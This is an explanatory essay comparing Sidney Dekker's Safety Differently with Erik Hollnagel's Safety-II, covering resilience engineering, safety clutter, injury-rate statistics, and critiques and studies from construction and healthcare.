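# Sidney Dekker's Safety Differently and its relation to Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II

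## Where Safety Differently came from

Safety Differently is an approach to workplace safety that the researcher Sidney Dekker named in 2012. Dekker defines safety as the presence of capacities that make work go well, treats workers as a resource, and wants companies to cut their safety paperwork. The approach is closely related to Safety-II, which another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, set out around the same time. Both men came to their ideas through resilience engineering, a small research field, and thought that the usual way of managing safety had stopped producing much progress.

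Dekker works in human factors, the study of how tools, tasks and organizations shape what people do. He took his doctorate at Ohio State University in 1996 and became a professor at Lund University in Sweden. According to the author's note in his book *Just Culture*, he learned to fly the Boeing 737 after becoming a full professor and flew part-time for an airline out of Copenhagen. He later moved to Griffith University in Brisbane, where he founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab.

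### Resilience engineering and everyday work

In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes, with the injury as the last. Removing an earlier domino would prevent the injury. Over the following decades investigators widened their search for causes from broken machines to human error and then to poor organization, but most still treated an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper for European air traffic management, Hollnagel and three co-authors say the resulting impasse was the main reason resilience engineering arose in the 2000s.

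Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working when conditions change or something unexpected happens. Fourteen researchers held the field's first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Dekker wrote up their discussions for a 2006 book that Hollnagel edited with David Woods and Nancy Leveson. In a review of the field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, recall that "resilience" at that time meant a system's ability to maintain its required functions before, during and after an adverse event.

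Researchers in the field begin with ordinary days. When staff are short, a part is late or two goals conflict, people adjust what they do so that the job still gets done. They call these adjustments performance variability. The adjustments nearly always work, but occasionally one of the same kind ends badly. An investigator who studies only the bad day will see that a worker departed from the plan and will probably conclude that this was the cause, though workers may well have departed from the plan in the same way on the hundred days before without coming to harm.

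The field distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is work as plans and rules describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people actually carry it out. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) notes that the distinction goes back to French ergonomists writing in 1955.

*More Views from Elsewhere* (HindSight, 2017), a set of short accounts by hospital staff, gives a plain example. Whoever requests an X-ray must fill in and sign the request form. In the operating room that person is usually the surgeon, who is scrubbed and sterile and cannot pick up a pen. So the anesthetist often signs instead, against the rules, and the radiographers accept the form. Radiology managers refused to believe that their own staff were allowing this.

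Hollnagel thinks better rule-writing would not close the gap permanently, because any plan for work depends on a guess about the conditions, which rarely stay the same. Makers of computer chips and medicines can come close to controlling them, at considerable cost, but most industries cannot. The gap does little harm when people plan their own day, since they notice the mismatch and correct it. It is much harder to correct when someone plans for others at a different time and place, with late or incomplete information. Hollnagel would find out what shapes the work and keep its variability within acceptable limits, rather than force the work to match the plan or keep rewriting the plan to match the work.

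Those limits matter because practice is sometimes worse than the plan. In another of the HindSight accounts, a nurse reports that doctors, usually anesthetists, almost always push too much air into patients' lungs during resuscitation. Guidelines warn against this and the anesthetists know it harms patients, but they do not notice they are doing it.

### More rules, little more progress

Dekker objected to how companies and regulators responded to the gap, which was mostly to write more rules and check harder that people followed them. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, an article for American safety professionals, collected figures on the growth in rules and compliance. Between 1974 and 2008, by one count he cites, the number of safety statutes doubled and the number of regulations interpreting them grew a hundredfold. Across 116 countries, the number of companies with an occupational health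 and safety certificate rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009. Around 2001, aviation was adding more than 200 new policies, rules and pieces of guidance a year, while its accident rate stayed flat. Nobody knew which rules kept aircraft safe, so the old ones stayed in force.

Dekker describes a professional wildlife surveyor in Australia who has to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with steel-capped boots, safety glasses and long sleeves buttoned at the wrist. He remarks that the outfit may bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate. In 2008 BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage. Two years later its Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.

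Dekker credited regulation and standardization with great gains in safety during the twentieth century. He attributed much of the later growth in safety bureaucracy to other causes: companies that contract out dangerous work and then demand paperwork from the contractors, changes in liability and insurance, and technology that makes it easy to monitor workers. In 2014 he recommended a balance between safety that a bureaucracy controls and safety that workers manage.

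Dekker was less careful with a 2009 study of construction safety by Hallowell and Gambatese. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives ratings over several rounds. The panel rated support from upper management near the top, and written policies, record-keeping, incident investigation and emergency planning near the bottom. Dekker concluded that having the low-rated items "makes no real safety difference." The ratings can't support that conclusion, because they are evidence of what experts believe works, and the study did not compare injuries with and without those items.

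### The plateau

The fullest statement of the complaint came after the program had its name. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), which the journal printed in its 2016 volume, started from two observations. In many industries, the count of minor injuries and incidents had stopped falling, like a curve nearing an asymptote, a line it approaches but never reaches. And companies with very low counts were still having disasters that took them by surprise. Dekker and the safety consultant Pitzer reviewed the safety literature to see whether the same management practices could explain both.

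One belief they dispute is that minor incidents and fatal accidents have the same causes, so a company that prevents the first will also prevent the second. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found a strong negative correlation between incident rate and fatalities (r = −0.82). More people died where fewer incidents were reported. Airlines show a similar pattern, with passengers more likely to die on airlines that report fewer incidents. In his 2014 article, Dekker suggested that low counts of reported incidents might be a sign of workplaces where bosses do not want bad news. If so, the Finnish figures are a reason to distrust a low count, but not to stop preventing small injuries.

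Dekker and Pitzer argue that the rule-breaking found in most accident reports proves very little about what causes accidents, although safety managers take it as proof that breaking rules does. People also break rules on days when nothing happens, and the reports are weak evidence until someone counts those days too. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether some breaches are more dangerous than others.

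When bonuses, contracts and promotions depend on the injury rate, people also have a reason to keep the reported rate low. Dekker and Pitzer cite the US Government Accountability Office, whose experts suggested that rewarding low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. The office also found little research on the question. Dekker and Pitzer mention, without a reference, companies flying the bodies of dead workers to another country. The low numbers then reassure senior managers. The Macondo blowout followed six years of supposedly injury-free work.

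From this they conclude that practices built on compliance, control and quantification "could be partly responsible" for the plateau. They propose four ways this might happen: managers come to feel invulnerable, money and time go into activities that do not help, old controls stop people from adapting to the work in front of them, and bad news that an organization needs in order to learn never gets reported. They add that how much a practice still helps depends on how safe the industry already is and on the kind of safety at stake. One exception is the checklist that surgical teams run through before an operation, which does seem to protect patients, partly because teams use it in a calm and predictable moment.

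Dekker and Pitzer are right to hedge, because they describe no search terms or criteria for including studies, and they picked strands of research that already pointed toward the practices they suspected. Such a review can show that an explanation is plausible, but not how much of the plateau it accounts for. Nor can it rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the difficulty of improving on a number that is already low. René Amalberti, a safety researcher on whom Dekker draws heavily, thought that more rules would do little to break through such a plateau but that the existing effort might be necessary to stay on it, a possibility that matters to anyone planning to remove rules.

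Sources also differ on what has flattened. Dekker and Pitzer write mainly about minor injuries and incidents, and take the flattening as their starting point without measuring it. The trade magazine ISHN cites their paper, among others, as evidence that deaths have plateaued, and presents Safety Differently as one response. The Finnish study showed that injuries and deaths can follow different trends, so evidence of a plateau in one is not necessarily evidence of a plateau in the other.

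### An email, a website and a book

Dekker describes the origin of Safety Differently in his essay "I Am Not A Policy Wonk," which SafetyRisk's *Letting Go of Safety, Differently* reprints. He had recently arrived in Australia when several companies asked him to help them examine a feeling that safety was "getting stuck" in a culture of compliance. In 2012 he emailed representatives of Laing O'Rourke, Sunstate Cement, Queensland Rail, Origin Energy and other companies to invite them to a new round of discussions. The email's header was "Safety, Differently," with a comma, meaning "safety, but then differently."

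The large construction company Laing O'Rourke launched a campaign called Mission Zero in 2010. Its safety director, John Green, later told a Safety Differently forum that "safety is broken" and complained that construction's rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved in 15 years, according to SafetyRisk's *World's 3rd Largest Construction Company Dumps Zero Mantra*.

The name later lost its comma. Dekker was already planning a book with the same title, and his editors disliked the punctuation. Then Daniel Hummerdal, his graduate student at the time, asked to use the phrase for a website, and a web address cannot contain a comma. The name also became a trademark. On its page *Safety Differently*, the consultancy Art of Work sells services under the name and credits the research of both Dekker and Hollnagel.

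*Safety Differently: Human Factors for a New Era* is the second edition of Dekker's *Ten Questions About Human Error*. CRC Press released it on 23 June 2014 with a 2015 copyright date, so it is cited under both years. In the first edition, Dekker compared the typical answers of human factors specialists with newer research. The second edition is more of a program. In it, Dekker argues that people are the source of insight about safety, not the weak point in an otherwise safe system, as the older view held. He says managers should be quicker to trust people and to mistrust bureaucracy. He also says they should treat safety as an ethical duty toward those who do dangerous work, when it had become a matter of accounting to superiors and regulators. The book's eight chapters include discussions of "human error" as an explanation, people as a problem to control, and new technology and automation.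 Dekker counts technology and automation among the reasons for a new approach because they have given workers new roles and new ways to fail.

That same month he gave a keynote at Safety 2014, a conference of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Safety 2014* (2014) reported that a few people walked out and many more stayed. He began by saying how far workplace deaths and injuries had fallen since the late nineteenth century, so the plateau he objected to followed a long decline.

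### Hollnagel's texts in the same years

Hollnagel was meanwhile publishing on the same subject. His working paper *A Tale of Two Safeties* (2012), from the year of Dekker's email, developed the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II and argued that organizations that attend only to failures stop noticing what goes right. A journal published it in 2013, and Safety+Health's *Safety I and Safety II* treats it as the seminal text. The EUROCONTROL white paper followed that September and gives the shortest definitions. Safety-I is the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, and Safety-II is the view that it means as many things as possible going right under varying conditions. Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II* appeared in 2014, the same year Dekker's went on sale.

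Dekker developed the program further in later work, especially its criticism of paperwork. In 2017 he presented a documentary, *Safety Differently: The Movie*, about three organizations that cut back and decentralized their safety bureaucracy. The summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Safety Differently* puts the cost of compliance and bureaucracy in general, not just safety paperwork, at up to 10% of GDP, or about eight weeks of each person's working year. Dekker's (2018) book *The safety anarchist* argues for less bureaucracy and more reliance on workers' expertise.

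## How the program is meant to work: capacities, trust and less paperwork

Dekker asks companies to change what they look for when they judge safety, who decides how a job gets done, and how much paperwork it requires. He expects the changes to support one another. For instance, workers who can speak freely will tell managers which rules don't fit the job, and managers who stop rewarding a low injury count will hear about more of the injuries.

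### Capacities

Most companies judge their safety by counting injuries and investigating accidents. Dekker wants them to study ordinary successful work too, find out what makes it succeed, and strengthen whatever does.

In an article for Australian glider pilots, Dekker traces the idea to a Canadian health authority with some 25,000 employees, where one in 13 patients came to harm during care. The authority's investigations repeatedly found workarounds, shortcuts, ignored guidelines, miscalculations, missing tools and poor supervision. Dekker and his colleagues asked about the other 12 patients and spent time in the hospitals watching care that went well. They saw all the same workarounds and shortcuts, but they also saw more people voicing disagreement, more talk about risk after a run of successes, and more deference to whoever knew most rather than whoever was in charge. Staff could call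 a halt, and they fixed problems without waiting for an audit.

Dekker rightly calls this exercise "acutely unscientific." He gives no counts for either group of patients. The bad cases came from the authority's incident data and the good ones from his team's visits, so the difference in dissent may only reflect what investigators chose to record. Dekker also cites better evidence from Barton and Sutcliffe, who analyzed bushfire fighting and found that people had voiced their concerns about early warning signs more often in the incidents that ended well.

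In *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of the program and its relatives, Cooper (2020) lists the capacities Dekker usually names: workers can say no when production pressure is acute, bosses are willing to hear bad news and encourage dissent, and the organization commits itself to learning and repairing trust after a failure. Cooper, a consultant who has published widely on behavioral safety, replies that European law has backed a worker's right to stop unsafe work since 1989 and that many companies promote it. But Dekker is concerned with whether people can use that right, and a worker who has it may still expect to suffer for using it.

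In *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety*, Dekker and Tooma (2022) describe how to repair trust after an incident. Everyone it affected works out together what harm it did, what each person now needs, and who will do what by when. This replaces an inquiry into which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be. Dekker and Tooma say that an organization can punish or learn, but not both at once. That seems too absolute, though an inquiry that may end in dismissal does give people a reason to keep quiet. In *Do Safety Differently*, Dekker and Conklin reserve blame for matters such as drug or alcohol use, according to a review in the construction magazine ENR.

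Dekker and the lawyer Tooma propose an index of six capacities for boards that want a number to replace injury rates. They took the capacities from court decisions and statutes on due diligence, the care that the law expects company directors to take over safety. A company would start with one simple measure for each capacity, scaled to a million hours worked, and combine the measures into a single score.

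| Capacity | First measure |
|---|---|
| Acquiring and keeping up safety knowledge | Insights gathered from workers |
| Understanding the work and its risks | Learning reviews held |
| Providing enough resources for safety | Capacity assessments carried out |
| Responding to risks and unsafe events | Investigations of work that went well |
| Demonstrating engagement and compliance | Legal compliance audits |
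| Assurance | Share of workers' insights put to use |

Dekker and Tooma admit that companies could manipulate this index just as they can manipulate injury rates. A manager who needs a better score can hold more learning reviews whether or not anyone learns from them. A board could not learn from any of the six measures whether a worker was able to refuse a dangerous job on a given day, and collecting them adds paperwork. Some of the replacements under development, such as a severity rate and a rate of significant events, again count things that went wrong.

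Cooper mainly objects that companies have tried this before. Construction firms in Australia have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to track what they do to manage safety, and researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and injuries. Cooper would therefore keep counting injuries alongside any positive measure. The Australian indicators mostly counted management activities, as does the first version of the index, so his findings are strong evidence against that version. They do not show that Dekker's capacities are useless.

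Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) partly answer him in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*. They recruited 31 North American utilities and construction companies. Trained assessors visited work sites and recorded what share of the high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads or possible falls from height, had a safeguard that would still work if someone made a mistake. For each additional percentage point of hazards with such a safeguard, a company had about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the following four months.

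The assessors also scored the safety briefings that crews hold before a job. The scores depended partly on whether every crew member took part and whether the crew discussed stopping work if something changed, which is much closer to what Dekker has in mind. Companies with better briefings had more serious injuries afterward. Bayona and colleagues suggest that these companies may simply report more openly, but they did not test this. The results are correlations. The positive measure that did well was a count of physical safeguards, which few traditional safety managers would object to.

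### Trust

Dekker would move decisions about how to work safely toward the people with the most expertise. These are often the people doing the job, who are the first to notice that conditions have changed. By contrast, managers who see workers as the weak link put up posters, watch for violations, announce zero tolerance and write another rule after each accident.

One way to draw on that expertise is a learning team, which brings the people who do a job together with technical experts to compare how the job was designed with how it is actually done. A team can meet after an accident, a success or an ordinary shift. Another way is the micro-experiment, a small trial that a company can easily reverse. A depot might drop one form on one shift for a month and watch for trouble before dropping it everywhere. A supermarket chain later tested a much bolder version of the idea. Dekker expects procedures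 to fit the work better, responses to unexpected events to be faster, and workers to stop hiding their adaptations from the boss.

Cooper sees a danger in this. Dekker has called for "Safety Anarchists," described as "people who trust people more than process," and titled a book *The Safety Anarchist*. Cooper takes anarchy to mean disorder, as the dictionary defines it, and asks whether disorder can keep anyone safe. His example is deep-sea fishing, one of the most dangerous industries, where skippers decide alone and keep fishing as conditions get worse. According to research he cites, the risk of a fatal event is about 1 in 100 per exposure when individuals make their own decisions without regulation or constraint. He adds that the rate of fatal incidents halves where the fishing industry has formal safety structures.

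Much of this misses what Dekker proposes. A skipper who decides alone has nobody to overrule him, whereas Dekker wants crews who can disagree with the boss and stop the job. He would also keep some rules. Dekker and Tooma say the legal rules on confined spaces, work at height and hazardous chemicals grew out of "bitter experiences" and deserve a board's attention. A halving of deaths under formal safety structures is a good argument for keeping such rules.

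But part of the objection still holds. The skipper is also an expert at the sharp end and has every reason to care about the weather, yet he keeps fishing. Expertise does not remove the pressure to bring home a catch, and a crew paid from that catch might all feel it too. Dekker's safeguards work best when someone on the spot wants to stop. If nobody does, a limit set on shore may be the only thing that turns the boat around. A rule can also help a lone deckhand who wants to stop, because he can point to it instead of winning an argument with the skipper.

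Cooper proposes a partnership instead, arguing that managers control the money and workers control how safely the work gets done. This is close to the balance Dekker himself recommended in 2014.

### Less paperwork and less counting

In 2018 Dekker and three colleagues, led by Andrew Rae, gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) summarize the 2018 team's account of how clutter builds up. A company duplicates effort when it runs several activities for the same purpose. It generalizes when it applies a rule outside the setting where it made sense, such as making office staff follow the protocols of a high-risk work site. It over-specifies when it turns a simple precaution into a long procedure.

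Clutter stays because adding safety work is easier than removing it. An accident or a worried client prompts a new form, but hardly anything prompts a company to review the old ones. According to research quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organizations studied required evidence before adding a safety activity. But a manager who removes one may have to explain the decision after the next accident.

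Dekker and Tooma say that governments are responsible for only a small part of compliance demands, and that companies generate most of them themselves or impose them on one another through contracts. Dekker wants to cut these demands to improve safety as well as save time. In *Do Safety Differently*, he and Conklin argue that clutter can compound risk and make it harder to see. A supervisor with a complete file of signed forms may believe that a dangerous job is under control when it is not. In *Safety Theater* (2025), his latest book on the subject, Dekker blames much of the clutter on the desire for a perfectly safe workplace.

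It is hard to know what to cut. Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work on 11 construction sites. They concluded that much clutter consists of useful activities done too often, in the wrong place, or in a form that workers can't use. A company should redesign these and remove only activities that have little value however people do them. They warn that cutting too broadly may remove real protection. They also say that nobody has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries.

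Cooper agrees that a few good procedures work better than many bloated ones, and cites research in coal mines to support this. He disagrees with Dekker about management systems as a whole. The US commission on the Macondo blowout found that BP lacked an effective safety management system, and Cooper takes this as evidence that such systems are vital. BP's earlier complaint about too many risk processes is compatible with this finding, since a company can have many processes and still not manage its main risks.

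Dekker also criticizes the injury count. Dekker and Tooma point out that supervisors, often with safety staff, decide for themselves whether to record an injury, so bonuses and contracts tied to a low count can influence what they record. Dekker and Tooma cite a US safety manager who went to jail for falsifying injury records. Most cases are surely less extreme, but US agencies themselves admit that under-reporting is a problem, according to BCSP's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation*. Dekker expects that companies that drop injury targets will hear about more injuries and near misses, so their recorded injury rate might rise.

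Even an honest count can mislead, because recordable injuries are rare in any one company. The usual measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a company of that size with 2 recordable injuries has a TRIR of 2.0. If it has 4 injuries the next year, its TRIR doubles to 4.0, and someone will probably have to explain the increase to the board.

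A change in the number of injuries from one year to the next may be due to chance. If injuries happen independently of one another and at a steady average of λ per year, the probability of exactly N injuries in a year is λᴺe^(−λ)/N!, the Poisson distribution. With an average of 2, the company will have 4 or more injuries about one year in seven, and none about as often, even if nothing changes.

The same reasoning gives a range for the underlying rate. The exact 95% interval is about 0.24 to 7.2 injuries a year after a year with 2 injuries, and about 1.1 to 10.2 after a year with 4. These intervals overlap heavily. If the rate never changed, two years with 6 injuries in total would split at least as unevenly as 4 and 2 about 69% of the time, so chance could easily explain the doubling. A real deterioration could also explain it, and the board cannot tell from these numbers which it was.

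A larger company, with 10,000 workers and 200 recordable injuries, also has a TRIR of 2.0, but its confidence interval is only about 1.7 to 2.3, and a jump to 400 injuries would be far too large to attribute to chance. Dekker and Tooma are therefore wrong that changes in injury rates never reach statistical significance, although they are right about most companies and most years.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) tested TRIR on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They built a model for each company from its past TRIR and checked how well it predicted later results. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in TRIR was random, and that a company needed more than 100 months of data before its past rate predicted much. To report a TRIR of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million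 hours of work, a year's work for 150,000 people. They found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths.

"Random" here means that past rates were poor predictors, not that injuries have no causes or can't be prevented. Deaths are also so rare that a weak association with TRIR could be hard to detect. Still, the study is strong evidence against judging a manager or choosing a contractor by a year's injury rate, as companies often do.

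Bayona and colleagues later found that companies with a lower TRIR over the previous 18 months held better briefings and had safeguards on more of their high-energy hazards. Each extra recordable injury per 200,000 hours was associated with a drop of nearly 4 percentage points in the share of hazards with a safeguard. TRIR over a longer period therefore does seem to give some information about conditions on site. The study did not test whether TRIR predicts deaths, so it does not change Hallowell and colleagues' finding on that question.

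These statistics also limit what Dekker's supporters can claim. If a company throws out half its forms, its TRIR the next year is very weak evidence of how the change affected safety, whether the rate rises or falls.

### No instructions

Managers who hear Dekker speak tend to ask him how to put the program into practice. In the essay that SafetyRisk reprints, he refuses to give them steps, milestones or a checklist. He thinks many of them want someone to tell them what to do, after one talk and no reading, and that a procedure handed down from above would contradict the idea. He calls the request an "escape from freedom," a phrase from the social scientist Erich Fromm. He names some methods, including micro-experiments and appreciative inquiry, which starts from what already works well, but people in each organization have to decide for themselves what to change.

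Cooper is harsher, concluding from the missing instructions that the program has no methods of its own. He says its followers take the ideas from Dekker and the tools from conventional safety management, such as talks before a job, pauses to check for hazards, and workers' involvement in investigations. If injuries then fall, nobody can tell whether the ideas or the old tools caused the drop.

Learning teams and micro-experiments are methods, so the charge that Safety Differently has none goes too far, although consulting workers and trying things on a small scale are hardly new. Cooper's point about credit is harder to answer, because two companies can both say they practice Safety Differently while one removes rules and the other only holds more meetings. If the results disappoint, a supporter can say that the managers never understood the idea. Dekker's reason for withholding a procedure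 fits the rest of his thinking, but anyone testing the program first has to record what a particular company changed.

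## How Safety Differently and Safety-II compare

Dekker and Hollnagel agree on most of what is wrong with conventional safety management. Hollnagel offers a theory of why work succeeds and fails, and a way to study it. Dekker accepts most of the theory and adds an ethical and political case against bureaucratic control.

### Hollnagel's argument

Hollnagel set out his case in the EUROCONTROL white paper. In 2015 he, Wears and Braithwaite published a version for healthcare, in which they explain more of the reasoning.

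They argue that people who define safety by how little goes wrong, as Safety-I does, also assume that they can understand a system by taking it apart and that each part either works or fails. On this view, a failed part must have caused the accident, so the investigator finds that part and repairs it or puts a barrier around it. If the part is a person, the remedy is usually stricter compliance.

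These assumptions suit a pump, and Hollnagel thinks they were also reasonable enough for industry in the 1970s, when systems were simpler and depended less on one another. He thinks they fail for a hospital ward or an air traffic control room, where the same nurse or controller does the job slightly differently every day.

He then asks the reader to imagine an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. It goes right the other 9,999 times, yet regulators and investigators study, and databases record, almost nothing but the one failure. The figure is illustrative, and real rates vary enormously. The EUROCONTROL paper puts the probability of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at 1.4 in 10 million, while the healthcare version puts the failure rate for hospital patients at a few percent to 10%, depending on how one counts.

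Hollnagel's central claim is that performance variability produces both the 9,999 successes and the one failure. People make everyday adjustments with too little time and information, so the adjustments are only approximate. Occasionally several of them combine unexpectedly, and someone gets hurt although no single part failed. The conditions behind the accident, such as a nurse's headache or an argument between two departments over resources, may be gone by the time an investigator arrives.

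If this is right, a manager who eliminates variability also eliminates the adjustments that make work succeed. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite give the example of a clinical guideline of fifty or more pages for a common complaint such as headache. An emergency doctor who read and followed all of it for every patient with that complaint would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

Safety-II defines safety by how much goes right. Hollnagel and his co-authors want safety staff to spend some of their time on work that goes well, and to choose which events to study by how often they happen as well as how much harm they do.

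Hollnagel presents Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I, not a replacement. He and his co-authors say that most adverse events are simple or can be treated as simple, and that many existing methods can stay. But in the healthcare paper they also say that safety "cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work." Taken literally, that would rule out even speed limits, so it is understandable that some readers thought Hollnagel rejects rules.

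If every job either succeeds or fails, counting successes also adds no information, because the number of successes is the number of jobs minus the number of failures. Halving the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 is the same change as raising the success rate from 99.99% to 99.995%. Anything new in Safety-II therefore has to come from studying how the successes happen. In *What is the full story behind safety I and safety II*, a podcast episode on Hollnagel's 2014 book, Provan and Rae point out that his early examples are cases where success and failure are exact opposites.

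Hollnagel's best-known tool for this is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst lists the functions that a piece of work depends on, such as prescribing a drug or checking a record, describes how each can vary, and traces how variation in one affects the others. The analyst then looks for ordinary variations that could reinforce one another, which is the "resonance" in the name. The organization can try to reduce variation that leads toward harm and increase variation that leads toward good results.

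Such a study can turn up safeguards that nobody designed. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) includes an anecdote about an experienced hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners around the time of surgery, though this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the physicians to ask whether they meant it. Managers who knew only the written procedure could have removed this check by giving the secretary other duties.

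### Where the programs differ

Provan and Rae explain that the two programs sound so similar because Hollnagel and Dekker both draw on Jens Rasmussen, who saw accidents as emerging from the changing interplay of people, technology and organizations. Rae says that simplifying Hollnagel's or Dekker's ideas far enough leaves Rasmussen's.

| | Safety-II | Safety Differently |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | As many things as possible go right under varying conditions | Positive capacities are present |
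| Aim | Work that functions as intended, which includes being productive | Safer work, with less bureaucracy and more say for workers |
| View of workers | A resource that makes the system flexible | A resource, and experts who should have more authority |
| Method | Studies of everyday work, including FRAM | Learning teams, small trials and removal of clutter |
| Attitude to rules | Keep many of them, but expect people to adjust to conditions | Cut those that do not help, and ask workers which they are |

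Hollnagel and Dekker differ most in why they distrust rules. Hollnagel makes the practical objection that nobody who writes a rule can foresee all the conditions in which people will have to apply it. Dekker agrees, but he also objects to what companies use the rules for. Glover (2022) reports a talk in Berlin in which Dekker attacked the idea that safety is a "bureaucratic accountability," a matter of reporting good numbers to superiors. He told the audience to stop counting lost-time injuries, the ones that keep someone off work, because people learn to keep quiet when injuries are counted. Dekker's argument is about power and honesty, and someone could accept everything Hollnagel says about variability without accepting it.

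In the same talk Dekker suggested treating an incident as a stress test, with investigators asking whether it could have gone worse and, if so, why it didn't. An organization passes if skilled people or spare resources contained the damage, and fails if it was only lucky. This is very close to Hollnagel's approach, since Dekker is looking for what went right during an incident.

Dekker often treats the names as interchangeable. In Berlin he spoke of "Safety 2 or Safety differently" as one thing that began in 2012. In a 2020 paper, he, David Provan, David Woods and Andrew Rae used Safety-II in the title and called the resulting practice "safety differently."

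Cooper groups both programs under the label "New View" and reports that Hollnagel accepts the label for neither. By Cooper's account, he excludes Safety Differently because one of its objectives is to reduce injuries, and Safety-II because resilience engineering is an alternative or complement to safety. Cooper paraphrases these statements rather than quotes them. The contrast between the programs is less sharp in the healthcare white paper, where a system still counts as unsafe if adverse outcomes occur. But Hollnagel's interest extends well beyond injuries. He describes spending on Safety-II as an investment in productivity, and Cooper says that in 2020 he announced a further step, "Synesis," which merges safety, quality and production into one management system.

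### Combining control with adaptability

In *Safety II professionals* (2020), Provan, Woods and colleagues try to connect these ideas to the work safety staff already do. They describe two modes of safety management. In centralized control, their version of Safety-I, the organization decides in advance what is safe and makes the work follow the plan. In guided adaptability, their version of Safety-II, the organization helps people adapt safely when the plan doesn't fit.

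Centralized control requires five capacities. When a crew has to replace a valve in a chemical plant, for example, the company analyzes the hazards of the job, implements controls such as draining the pipe and issuing a permit, and monitors whether the crew follows them. It also delegates authority, so that everyone knows which manager can approve a change, and standardizes its safety culture, so that everyone gives safety the same priority.

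Guided adaptability requires four more:

- **Anticipation:** planners ask what could make the plan wrong, such as a late start that pushes the job into the night, and watch for it.
- **Readiness to respond:** the company keeps people, time and equipment in reserve, and lets the crew use them.
- **Synchronization:** the crew, the control room and the supplier keep one another informed, so that a change by one does not surprise the others.
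- **Proactive learning:** the company studies ordinary valve jobs to find out where they are fragile before anyone gets hurt.

The crew still needs the drained pipe and the permit. Provan and colleagues say that guided adaptability builds on centralized control because a plan is a reasonable place to start, and they summarize the change as moving from "plan and conform" to "plan and revise." Elsewhere in the paper they call the two modes "diametrically opposed," which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one builds on the other. The first description fits their proposals better, since they expect safety professionals to insist on compliance in some situations and support departing from the plan in others.

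This job is much harder than auditing because the safety professional has to decide which adaptations to encourage, find extra people for a short-staffed team, and persuade managers to give up production when nobody is sure how much margin is left. Provan and colleagues even suggest that companies celebrate when including the cost of safety in a bid loses them the contract.

They say little about how to tell a safe adaptation from a dangerous one before seeing the result. Managers, safety professionals and workers have to judge each case in context. Provan and colleagues also call their account of the new role tentative, because they derived it from theory and not from observing people in the role.

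### Safety-II in a hospital

People in healthcare have welcomed Safety-II enthusiastically but found it difficult to use. Hospitals already struggle to learn from their adverse events, and everyday work adds a nearly endless number of cases to study. Verhagen and colleagues suggest starting with problems that conventional investigations have identified as urgent, then studying how staff normally do the work involved. They would standardize repetitive, predictable tasks and leave staff more freedom where patients and conditions vary.

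They also find that many FRAM studies end with a detailed description but no clear next step. Hollnagel's advice to dampen harmful variation sounds a lot like Safety-I, and he does not explain how to do this without constraining people. Few studies have tested whether a Safety-II project improved anything. Verhagen and colleagues think it is paradoxical to judge such projects by adverse events, and would rather assess abilities such as learning and responding. Those abilities are worth assessing, but a hospital that claims to have become safer should eventually harm fewer patients.

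Roos, Zwaan and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, moved from describing practice to changing it. They worked in a Dutch emergency department that sees about 45,000 patients a year. Between November 2021 and July 2022, a medical student and a resident followed the diagnosis of 40 adults who came in with abdominal pain, chest pain, breathlessness or fever. They recorded when each step happened, from the patient's arrival to admission or discharge, without looking for errors.

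The study ran in three cycles of eight weeks. In each one the researchers compared the patients' timelines, picked out differences in how staff had worked, and took them to a meeting of doctors, nurses and patient representatives. The meeting decided which variations were worth copying and designed a change, and the researchers looked for the change in the next cycle. The hospital made five:

- a template for recording what the referring doctor said on the phone
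- a list of information sources that senior doctors trusted
- face-to-face supervision by internal medicine consultants during office hours
- blood samples at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is
- lipase, a test for inflammation of the pancreas, in the standard blood tests

Roos and colleagues report that staff followed the five changes in 67% to 100% of cases, but give separate figures for only three. By the last cycle, all office-hours supervision took place face to face, and consultants documented 75% of office-hours referrals to internal medicine. In the first cycle, staff had documented one referral in ten. Staff took blood at triage from 6 of 9 patients, up from 2 of 7, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. Seven other specialties later adopted versions of the template.

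Roos and colleagues did not design the study to test whether diagnosis improved. They had follow-up information on only 20 patients, and the working diagnosis changed in five of them. The staff chose the changes mostly because they expected to save time or lose less information. Those are sensible reasons, but they don't show that fewer diagnoses were missed. Routine lipase tests might catch more disease or just produce more false alarms.

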